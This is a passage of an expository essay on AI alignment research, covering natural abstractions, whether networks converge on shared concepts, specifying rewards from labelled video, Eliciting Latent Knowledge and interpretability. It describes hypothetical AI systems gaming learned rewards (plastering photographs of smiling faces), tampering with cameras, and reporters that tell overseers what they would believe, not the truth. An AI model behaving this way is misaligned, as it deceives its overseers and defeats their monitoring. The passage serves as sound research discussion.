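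Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) later argued more generally, in *Concept Alignment*, that people and machines have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Later experiments have modelled the person's attention in more detail. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds biases in what people attend to when they simplify a task, infers those biases from behaviour, and tests the method on a small problem and in a driving simulator. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect something while showing a robot what to do, such as someone carrying tea across a room who might not think about the rug. The robot asks for another demonstration in which the person pays attention to the neglected feature. It then uses a separate *β* for each feature, so that it draws firm conclusions only about the features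 the person was attending to.

Inferring beliefs and rewards together remains difficult. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for groups of interacting agents, estimates beliefs from behaviour and then infers rewards given those beliefs. It leaves joint inference for future work and warns that its reward estimates for situations outside the recordings should be treated with caution.

In the grid and driving studies, the person's model is a variation on one that the machine or its designers already have. The person may be wrong about a button or overlook a door, but the machine has variables for the button and the door. To apply these methods to someone who believes in ghosts, the machine would have to invent a variable for something that its own model gives it no reason to include.

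### A concept the machine already has

A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that it combines two different problems. Suppose you and an alien discuss human happiness until you both mean exactly the same thing by it, but the alien doesn't care whether people are happy. There is nothing left to translate, but you may still need some form of feedback to make the alien care about happiness and not something similar. The other problem is disagreement about what exists, as with a child who believes in ghosts.

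The commenter also thought that what counts as a pointer would depend on the learner. An alien that obeys commands would need only a clear sentence, while an alien that learns from rewards would need some labelled examples. For an alien that only neurosurgery could change, you would have to identify the right cluster of neurons. The commenter said that if a pointer has to get each of these aliens to do what we mean, finding one starts to look like the whole alignment problem.

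Wentworth replied that the pointers problem is partly about whether a matching concept exists. If one exists, a pointer is possible, but someone still has to construct it. The sentence, the examples and the choice of neurons all have to single out the intended thing. In his view, getting the alien to act on the specification is not part of the problem.

Both can be right about this, but the commenter's distinction is useful to a designer because the two failures have different remedies. A few labelled mornings can show which variable stands for the tea in the cup and which for the open red tin, but labelling more mornings won't add a variable for caffeine if the model lacks one. Depression falls between these cases. The machine may have a variable for every symptom, so a designer could define depression as some combination of them, but the data alone wouldn't determine which combination people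 ought to accept.

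## Do models trained on the same world form the same concepts as people?

If a machine that watched the kitchen formed variables for tea, cups and people by itself, a designer would only have to find them. John Wentworth expects this to happen for many everyday concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that very different learners, including people and neural networks, will form the same high-level variables because the information in them is found in many places.

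One of his examples is daytime. Someone who measures bright light outside their house can be fairly sure that it is also bright outside the office, so a learner can predict light levels in both places from one variable. The exact angle of a leaf is almost useless for predicting anything else, so a learner with limited capacity has little reason to track it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that disputes the hypothesis, describes natural abstractions as fairly low-dimensional summaries of the information that matters for prediction. They help a designer only if different learners find the same summaries and people use those summaries in everyday thought and language.

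Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. So few examples can't rule out every other meaning a word might have, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who use the word, and neural networks don't.

### What two models must have in common

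Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be sure that another learner's model contains the information in one of its own variables. Their answer is that the variable has to be a natural latent. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of what both learners observe. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ).
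- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ, so *H*(Λ | *X*₁) and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) are both close to 0. Here *H*(Λ | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ for someone who knows *X*₁.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. The two batches are *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the coin's bias is Λ. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch by looking at the first, so the bias meets the first condition. Each batch gives an estimate of the bias that is usually within about 1.5 percentage points of 70%, so the bias roughly meets the second. If each batch were a single toss, the bias would fail the second condition badly.

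Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. If the bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, someone who has seen only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. Most of that uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. Their first theorem then implies that any variable that makes the two batches independent determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. Someone might describe the coin by its shape and weight distribution without giving a number for its bias. If that description makes the batches independent, it must still contain nearly all the information about which side came up more often.

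The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, and makes three assumptions:

- They divide the observations into the same two parts.
- Their models give the same probabilities for those observations.
- In each model, the latent variable makes the two parts independent.

Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. Her latent must be redundant because Bob might use the whole first batch of tosses as his, since that also makes the two batches independent. He must therefore be able to calculate Alice's latent from the first batch alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone. If the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still holds approximately.

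It guarantees that a translation exists, but doesn't provide one. Temperature is a natural latent for well-separated parts of a gas, so a model that simulates every molecule must contain enough information to calculate it, but the designer would still have to find the calculation. In the kitchen, the information about the hand's position might be spread across the variables *S* and *D*. Wentworth and Lorell also note that some sets of observations have no natural latent.

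The person's kitchen habits are like the coin, with two half-years of mornings as the two parts. If the person makes tea on 88% of mornings, each half-year gives an estimate of that rate that is usually within about 2.4 percentage points. Someone who already knows the rate learns little more about one half-year from the other. The rate is therefore roughly a natural latent, and a machine that predicts the mornings equally well must have that information.

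But how often a person drinks tea isn't the same as how much they like it. If the videos can't distinguish liking tea from drinking it out of habit, neither half-year determines whether the person likes tea, so liking tea fails the redundancy condition. Other recordings might distinguish the two, such as one of a morning when someone offers the person a free choice of drinks in another house. The theorem determines which concepts two models must share given certain observations, and the designer has to choose observations that make those concepts include the one people care about.

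### Objections to the theory

Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan reviewed Wentworth's work in *Natural Abstractions* (2023) and formally proved several of his results. They objected that these results hold only in infinite limits, while real learners see finite data. They also objected that the results don't cover how a mind encodes an abstraction, and that they depend on which variables one starts from. They worried, too, that there had been no major experiments, even though Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim.

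Wentworth agreed with the first two points and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorems allow for approximation errors, which partly answers the first point. They still don't specify where in a network the information is.

Wentworth disagreed about the starting variables. In his view, the physical world is already divided into local regions, and no sensible description would mix the states of five regions that are far apart. Jenner and colleagues replied that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from that centre, which mixes all of them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the hand and the kettle. Apart from a constant factor, *S* is the midpoint between them and *D* is the distance from one to the other, and both are sensible things to track. Wentworth can say that how a model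 describes things that are close together makes no difference to his theory, because the information is the same, but it does matter to a designer who wants to find the hand.

Wentworth said he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and was trying to find the right theory quickly, not to produce a defensible proof. Of the other readers who raised doubts, one asked which abstractions a learner can find with limited data and computing power. Another asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis, if examples of systems that use different abstractions did not. The second question is fair, because "many learners" and "similar abstractions" can both be interpreted loosely enough to fit the results.

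### Scoring how alike two networks are

Researchers in machine learning have tested a related claim by comparing trained networks. Two networks may use different numbers of variables, so researchers usually can't match the variables one by one. Instead, they give both networks the same items and compare which items each network represents as similar.

A common method is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Suppose there are 1,024 photographs, each with a caption. A vision model turns every photograph into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for every caption. For each photograph, a program finds the ten others with the most similar numbers. It then finds the ten captions closest to that photograph's caption, and counts how many of them belong to the ten photographs it found. If three do, that pair scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all the pairs. A score of 1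 means complete agreement, and unrelated models would get about 10 / 1,023, or 0.01.

Other methods compare the whole pattern of similarities. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, records how different each pair of items is within each system, then measures how well the resulting tables match. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities between all pairs. In model stitching, researchers instead connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained adapter and test whether the combined network still works.

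A designer could not use any of the similarity-based methods to find out whether a network has a separate variable for the hand, because rotating the axes of a graph leaves the distances between its points unchanged. A network that used *S* and *D* would therefore score as a perfect match for one that used *H* and *K*.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that were better at predicting text matched vision models more closely, though the highest alignment score was only 0.16.

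They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation. And networks tend to find simple solutions, which further narrows the likely outcomes.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Some learning methods make the similarity of two observations approximate

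log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

which measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur close together than they would by chance. Suppose kettles and cups occur together four times as often as they would by chance. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, the ratio is 4 for the pictures and 4 for the sentences, so both models learn the same similarities.

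Real pictures and sentences don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to show in a picture. They also accept that narrow systems might not converge, and that researchers may be pushing their models towards human ways of thinking. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models have similar structure but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to the statistical model of reality in this proof, because that model isn't a representation.

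### How much of the agreement is real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. When a network describes each item with many numbers and there are few items, measures such as CKA show some similarity even between unrelated networks. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which gives them more chances of a high score.

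To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the items so that pictures are no longer paired with their own captions, and recalculate the score each time. They then count only the part of the real score above the level that 95% of the shuffled scores fall below. If the real score is 0.40 and that level is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore agree more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the trend is limited to the nearest-neighbour score, and that there is no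 consensus on what the models are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that local and global measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

The score also depends on the number of pictures. With only 1,024, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number to 15 million. For a photograph of a car, a vision model can then find another car at the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The score between vision and language models fell sharply, but scores between two models of the same kind stayed about the same.

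Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, provide further comparisons:

| What was compared | Number of items | Nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models (chance) | 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Vision and language, best layers (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.143 |
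| Vision and vision, best layers (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.538 |
| Language and language (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | About 0.5 |

As a rough way to interpret the score of 0.14, suppose two models agree only on how to sort the 1,024 items into equal groups, and otherwise choose neighbours at random from the right group. They would score 0.14 with about 14 groups of 70 items each. The models may therefore agree on little more than which pictures show animals, buildings or food. By the same calculation, 0.008 with 15 million items corresponds to about 12,000 groups, so the lower score could reflect agreement on much finer categories, though even these might put tea-making and coffee-making together.

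Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision models weakens for newer language models. Herbst and colleagues think poor captions are partly responsible. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's exam performance and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With detailed captions it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a program shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. The agreement scores also rose above 0.3 with detailed captions. Both groups can be right, because agreement can rise with capability and still be far below the level two vision models reach with each other.

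### Models that learn without human words

A language model may represent tea because people write about tea. Its training text already divides the world into human concepts, so its agreement with people is weak evidence that a system learning from scratch would find the same ones. Vision models trained with captions have the same drawback. Those trained without captions are a better test, but people took most of their training photographs, and usually pointed the camera at something they had a word for. An overhead kitchen camera records whatever happens below it, so its footage isn't selected in this way.

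Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied systems that predict what will happen after an action. In five simulated settings, including a maze and a task with a rope, they trained the same kind of predictor on images processed by different vision models. The predictors generally became more alike during training when their vision models were transformers, a common type of network, but the predictor that used an older type of vision model did not become more like the others. In stitching tests, layers from one predictor often worked inside another when a small adapter converted between them.

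This suggests that learning to predict the same world can produce compatible variables. However, none of the settings contained people, all the predictors had the same design, and one of the vision models had learned from captions. The model that differed from the others also planned badly, succeeding 26% of the time on a pushing task, compared with 90% for the best model, so it may have differed partly because it hadn't learned the task well.

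Head-mounted cameras on small children provide less selective data. In 2024, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child. On average, the best network did about 70% as well on visual tests as a strong network trained on a large collection of photographs. The networks also learned broad categories, which is good evidence that some human categories can be found in raw video. But those tests generally use labelled examples to extract the categories from the network, so the designer would still have to supply the names.

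### Comparisons with people and brains

Similarity between two networks doesn't show that either is similar to a person, but Huh and colleagues give one encouraging case. Colours that look alike to people are also close together in representations built only from text, or only from how often colours occur together in images.

In 2020, Martin Hebart, Chris Baker and colleagues reported a larger test, in which people gave 1.46 million answers about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out. Because people disagree, even a perfect model could predict only about 67% of the answers, compared with 33% for guessing. Lukas Muttenthaler, Simon Kornblith and colleagues used these answers to test vision networks in 2023. A network's training data and objective had a large effect on how well it matched people's answers, but its size and architecture had almost none. The networks represented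 food and animals well, but not objects connected with royalty or sport.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the Platonic representation, whatever brings models closer to it should also bring them closer to brains. The result on size doesn't fit this prediction well, although it concerns people's judgements and not their brain activity.

Brain recordings give a more favourable picture of learning without labels. In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise objects accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. In 2021, Chengxu Zhuang, Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained without labels could predict neural responses as well as the best supervised networks, and that training on video from children's head cameras also produced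 brain-like representations. In both studies, the researchers predicted each neuron's response from a fitted combination of many network variables, so a close match shows that the network contains the relevant information, but not that any single variable does the same job as a neuron.

### From similar pictures to the concept of a goal

The kitchen program needs finer distinctions than these tests measure. It has to distinguish this person from a guest in the same dressing gown, and reaching for the tea from reaching for the red tin. Two models could agree completely on which pictures show a person in a kitchen and still differ on both distinctions.

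*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights, it could represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Measuring what the state varies with doesn't show which it represents. The same ambiguity arises for a variable that is active when there is tea in the cup and also when the red tin is open. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task. Stitching partly tests this, because the second network has to use what it receives from the first.

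There is some direct evidence about goals. In 2023, Gala Stojnić, Moira Dillon and colleagues showed 11-month-old infants simple animations of agents moving towards objects, much like Woodward's experiments with hands and toys. The infants expected an agent to keep going to the same object rather than the same place, and to take an efficient route. Neural networks trained on similar animations didn't reproduce these expectations. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already reported nearly perfect accuracy on most of these tasks using a program with a built-in concept of an agent with goals.

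Predicting the movements in the training videos wasn't enough for the networks to form a concept of a goal that they could apply to new cases, as infants do. The networks were small by today's standards and had seen far less than an 11-month-old has, so a larger one might do better.

### Honesty, daytime and snow

Other things people care about are even further from anything a camera records. Steven Byrnes discussed this with Wentworth in the comments on one of his essays. Byrnes had described a strategy for making AI safe in which researchers define the objects in a three-dimensional world, then use those definitions to specify what they want and prove what the AI will try to do. He doubted it would work, because honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and daytime are hard to describe in terms of objects with a location.

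Wentworth replied that his abstractions don't need a location. Daytime is natural because the information about it is spread over every place where someone could measure the light. This answers Byrnes's objection about daytime, but Wentworth didn't show that honesty works the same way. Part of it might, because if someone nearly always says what they believe, any large enough sample of their statements will show this to an observer who can tell what they believe. But whether a true but misleading statement counts as honest seems to depend more on what people decide to call honest than on any pattern in the statements.

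They also disagreed about concepts that people don't yet have. Wentworth expects an AI to use some, but thinks people could understand them, just as someone from a desert with no concept of snow could learn what snow is. He thinks it should then be fairly straightforward to model how people would value such things. Byrnes gave the example of someone offering to create "ems", copies of human minds that run on computers. He would decide whether he cared about their welfare by trying out analogies, perhaps reading some philosophy, and noticing which thoughts set off his inborn caring reactions. An AI could do the same if it had similar drives, but he thinks building such an AI would already solve most of the safety problem.

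Wentworth answered that the AI wouldn't need those drives itself, only a model of human reasoning good enough to work out what people would value. He also didn't want it to copy human reasoning about everything else. The designer of a cheap fusion generator may not think to ask whether others could turn it into a bomb, even though the designer would care about the answer. An AI that designed such machines would need to be better than people at noticing these problems, but still judge them by human values.

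Byrnes doubts that what generates human values can be separated from the rest of human reasoning, because people decide whether to care about emulated minds using the same mental activities they use to make sense of any confusing topic. A model of how people arrive at their values would then be a model of a whole human mind. Wentworth weakly expects that there is a natural boundary between the two. Neither had evidence that would settle this. Wentworth also suggested that if corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, turned out to be a natural concept, designers might be able to aim for it without first defining many of the other things people care about.

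## Can human labels or language identify the right concept?

Suppose a model trained on the kitchen videos has formed a variable for tea in the cup. The designer still has to pick out that variable from perhaps millions of others. People can label examples of the concept, describe it in words, or look for the variable inside the trained network.

### Marking moments in videos

Steven Byrnes has sketched a plan that relies on labelled examples. He calls it lousy but thinks it has some chance of working. An AI system watches many YouTube videos, and people label the moments that show human flourishing or in which someone says the words "human flourishing". These labels train a predictor like the one he thinks makes a child flinch at the thought of a hot kettle. If the system's world model contains a concept of human flourishing, the predictor should connect most strongly to that concept and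 more weakly to related ones such as love and wisdom. The developers then stop supplying labels, freeze the predictor's weights, and reward each of the system's thoughts in proportion to the predictor's output.

This can go wrong. Suppose a designer marks the moments when the person in the kitchen is enjoying their drink. A pattern for the person's enjoyment and a pattern for a smiling face are both active at every marked moment and at no other time. With the learning rule from the kettle example and a learning rate of 0.5, the first mark raises both weights from 0 to 0.5. Their sum is then 1, which is the correct output, so further marks don't change the weights. If the face pattern's activity is proportional to the number of faces, six photographs on the wall, each showing one smiling person, will score 3, while a person enjoying their tea scores 1.

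A reader of Byrnes's proposal worried that a system built to maximise happiness might cover the world with pictures of happy people. The designer could prevent this by including some videos of photographs and leaving them unmarked, which would gradually lower the weight of the face pattern, but only if the designer anticipated the problem with photographs.

The error becomes more serious as the system searches more plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 involves putting up photographs, and such plans score higher than any plan that makes the person happy. A system that compares 10 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. The predictor is equally accurate on the marked videos in all three cases.

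Byrnes expects problems even if the predictor finds the right concept. He describes "human flourishing" as a loose bundle of associations that no possible future will match perfectly. A very powerful system that looked for the best match might stop society from ever changing, or replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*. As the system learned more, the fixed weights might also stop picking out the concept, like those of the gosling's predictor. He is very unsure how bad the result would be, and thinks it might even be quite good.

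The reader favoured the strategy that Byrnes and Wentworth discussed, in which researchers first define the objects in a three-dimensional world. A system that had to describe the world in those terms would never count a photograph of a person as a person. The reader admitted that it probably wouldn't count a human mind running on a computer as a person either, unless someone programmed it to.

### Whose honesty?

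Videos also show what other people do, while a designer often wants to influence what the system itself does. If people mark a video of Alice deceiving Bob, the system may learn to dislike deception by anyone. Byrnes would be pleased if an AI system disliked being deceptive itself, but if it disliked people being deceptive, he would want it shut down before it escaped human control. In the kitchen, a system that learned to dislike spilt tea might keep the person away from the kettle, when the designer only wanted it to pour carefully.

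He calls this the first-person problem and doesn't know how to solve it. Developers could let the system act and then label its actions, but some of those actions might be dangerous. The labels also couldn't distinguish "I said something dishonest" from "someone caught me saying something dishonest", because people can only label the dishonesty they notice.

Byrnes is more hopeful about detecting when the predictors have stopped being reliable. If a system has separate predictors for being helpful, not deceiving anyone and not hurting anyone, a simple monitoring program could raise an alarm when they start to disagree in new ways. Deciding what should happen next is harder. A system that rejects every doubtful plan may do nothing, and its developers would then be tempted to make it less cautious. If the system is instead motivated to ask people for clarification, its idea of a fair question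 comes from the same learned concepts that the alarm was meant to check.

### A translator or a simulator

People can label outcomes only by what they can observe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and another searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering, since it can predict the misleading video.

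Developers could try to solve this by adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers would also be accurate in cases that people can't judge.

Two very different reporters would pass this training. A **direct translator** works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the kitchen, they would answer the question "Is there tea in the cup?" like this:

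| What the robot does | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Makes tea | Yes | Yes |
| Spills the tea in full view | No | No |
| Tapes a photograph of a full cup over the lens | No | Yes |

If the training data include only cases like the first two, both reporters get every answer right. But suppose the person labelling 1,000 training videos mistakes coffee for tea in 10 of them. The translator's answers will differ from those 10 labels, while the simulator's will match them, so training will favour the simulator.

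More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to have many. But a sufficiently capable system might fool all of them, and the researchers would rather not rely on extra sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Others have tried to make training prefer the translator even when the two reporters give the same answers. One idea, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the actions. But a simulator could pass this test by using that state as a source of random numbers. If the video leaves a 70% chance that the tea is decaffeinated, the simulator could answer "decaffeinated" for an arbitrary 70% of internal states. Such a simulator might still be simpler and faster than the translator.

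These arguments show that a bad reporter could emerge, not that one is likely to. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They say that translating may be the most natural way for a network to answer, because the predictor has already worked out most of what the reporter needs. A designer who trained a reporter on the kitchen videos wouldn't know whether it was a good or bad one until they tested it on a case where appearances were misleading and someone knew the truth.

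### How words become attached to variables

A designer who can use words may not need to mark any videos. One common type of vision-language model has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training uses a large collection of pictures with captions, and makes the numbers for a picture more similar to those for its own caption than to those for other captions. The model can then estimate how well each caption fits a new picture:

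P(*caption*) ∝ exp(100 × *similarity*)

If a video frame has a similarity of 0.30 to "a person drinking tea" and 0.27 to "a person drinking coffee", the first caption gets a probability of exp(3) / (exp(3) + 1), or 95%. The designer can pick out a concept by typing its name because millions of people have already supplied the labels by writing captions.

Even a model trained only on text can be easy to connect to pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Merullo and colleagues found in 2023 that a linear conversion from a vision model's numbers to a language model's input was often enough to produce accurate captions. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a few colour words with their computer colour codes, and it produced good codes for words it hadn't been shown. The few pairs worked like the short bilingual text in Armstrong's example, because the relations between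 colour words already resembled the relations between colours.

Captions have the same weakness as marked videos. If most photographs of tea-making include an open tin, the model may count the tin as evidence for "tea". Writing in a picture can also mislead it. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, and their vision-language model CLIP identified it as an iPod with over 99% confidence. CLIP had learned what usually appears with a word, including the written word itself. It is now an old model, but its mistake resembles that of the robot that glued a "decaf" label onto ordinary tea.

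### Does this count as grounding?

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, argues that language models remain ungrounded however well they write. He distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. To pass T2, a machine only has to converse like a person. To pass T3, it also has to deal with things in the world like a person, so it must be able to recognise a cat as well as talk about one. The man in Searle's Chinese room could carry out every step of a program that passed T2 without understanding Chinese. He couldn't become a T3 robot by carrying out a program, because seeing and grasping involve more than that.

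Harnad admits he is surprised by how much language models can do without grounding. He suspects language itself helps them, partly because the structure of sentences reflects the structure of what they describe, and this shows up in a large enough body of text. He still thinks verbal definitions depend on words that someone learned through the senses, as in his Chinese dictionary example. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, he describes language models as tools, like dictionaries, for a user who is already grounded. He also rejects the idea that attaching a language model to a robot would create a grounded hybrid. A robot that had learned to recognise things for itself would be like a toddler with a dictionary, in that the robot would be grounded but the language model would not.

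Coelho Mollo and Millière think an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system succeed. The information can reach the system through a long chain of causes. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a language model one more link in such a chain.

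The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument mainly on fine-tuning, a later stage of training that rewards accurate answers. Whether an answer is accurate depends on the world, so this training selects states that carry information about the world. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction may sometimes be enough by itself. For example, a network trained to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the pieces and affect its predictions.

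Their account treats a body or a camera as neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a language model gains nothing by sending commands to a separate robot controller. They are more interested in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what the robot sees and does with whether it succeeds.

Critics have replied that this sets the bar too low. One points out that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything, so this objection doesn't affect their conclusion about representation. Another critic asks what distinguishes a language model from an ordinary automatic controller, whose internal states engineers also choose because they lead to success. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the relation that matters is the one between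 a representation and the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field is still deeply divided over whether these models understand what they read and write.

The second condition is complicated in practice because people usually decide which answers count as accurate. Fine-tuning may therefore select states that track the facts, as the translator does, or states that track what the raters believe, as the simulator does. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a model's representations may be partly or wholly "alien", because it learned under pressures so different from those on people. A state could then meet their standard for grounding without matching any human concept that the designer wants to use.

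### Models that watch people

Tests suggest that vision-language models can often identify a person's goal from ordinary video. In 2025, Yuxuan Li, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues tested them on videos from head-mounted cameras. The models chose the wearer's goal from a list almost as accurately as people did, but were worse than people at inferring what the wearer believed and would do next.

Later that year, Veerabadran and colleagues studied what people wearing smart glasses wanted help with, using 3,477 recordings from 348 participants with known goals. When the goal was on a list, people identified it 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When models had to propose goals themselves, they came up with a relevant one only 55% of the time. The kitchen program would also have to propose goals itself, which is harder, since nobody would give it a list that included "make the guest feel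 at home".

Other researchers have used such models to supply rewards. In 2023, Juan Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with rewards based on CLIP's score for how well its picture matched a sentence. The researchers judged that it succeeded every time at kneeling, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position, 64% of the time at putting its hands on its hips, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. They had to make the simulation look more realistic, and found that larger versions of CLIP gave better rewards.

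A model can also appear to judge progress without looking closely at the video. In work published in 2025, Jason Ma and colleagues asked a vision-language model to estimate how much of its task a robot had completed in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising estimates, since later frames usually do show more progress. The researchers had to notice this shortcut before they could correct for it by shuffling the frames, so that the model had to judge them by their content. Shuffling worked for many of the more than 300 tasks they tried.

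In 2026, Tony Lee and colleagues compared a range of models as judges of real robot recordings and found that none did well on every task. Most available recordings show successes, which would teach a judge little about failure, so they made artificial failures, for instance by pairing a successful recording with an instruction the robot hadn't carried out. Rewards from their own trained judge improved a real robot's performance, but rewards from people still worked better.

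All of these models had learned from human language, so they are weak evidence about a model trained only on kitchen video. But a designer could use a vision-language model to label that video, and use the labels to find the corresponding variables in the video-trained model. One-sided errors in the labels could still reverse the inferred preference, as in the example of the tall mugs.

### Looking inside the network

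Interpretability researchers can now find many recognisable concepts in trained networks. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used one on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it. When they increased the feature's strength far beyond its normal range, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and claimed to be the bridge. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote, as well as correlating with the topic.

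A 2023 study by Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues also provides some evidence about goals. They studied a network trained by reinforcement learning to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, and found 11 internal channels that tracked where the cheese was. Changing the activity in these channels sometimes sent the mouse somewhere else. This control was only partial, because the network's goal varied with the situation and wasn't always the cheese.

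The features a researcher finds depend partly on the tool. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of the same language model, changing only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were the same. This is a milder form of the problem Locatello and colleagues found with their 12,000 models. A designer might find a single feature for tea in one run and separate features for green tea and black tea in another.

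Byrnes doubts that anyone could prove what the parts of a large world model mean, for four reasons:

- The world is complicated, so the model will be too.
- The things people care about, such as honesty and helpfulness, are fuzzy abstractions.
- The model keeps changing as the system learns.
- The system may consider plans that would make the world very different from anything it has seen, such as introducing a new technology.

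Automatic tools reduce the first difficulty, since a program can sort through millions of features and suggest names for them. Retesting a variable after each round of learning would help with the third, as long as nothing important happened between tests. The other two are harder to address. Researchers can check a feature for a bridge against pictures of bridges, but they would disagree about some examples of honesty. And a test can cover only situations that someone has recorded or imagined. Byrnes's objections apply most strongly to proof, and a designer who wanted only to catch the most common errors could accept weaker evidence.

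One of his own suggestions is to match the system's model with one that people can read, such as Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge. He expects a fuzzy match, in which several entries in one model correspond to several in the other and some entries in each have no counterpart. He takes slight hope from programs that learn to translate between two languages without paired sentences, using only how words relate to one another within each language. Similarly, if parts of two world models relate to one another in the same way, they may describe the same things. He also proposes training about 30,000 predictors, one for each word in a dictionary, to indicate what the system is thinking about. Developers would use the predictors for monitoring but keep them out of the reward, so the system would have less reason to fool them.

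### Have language models already learned human values?

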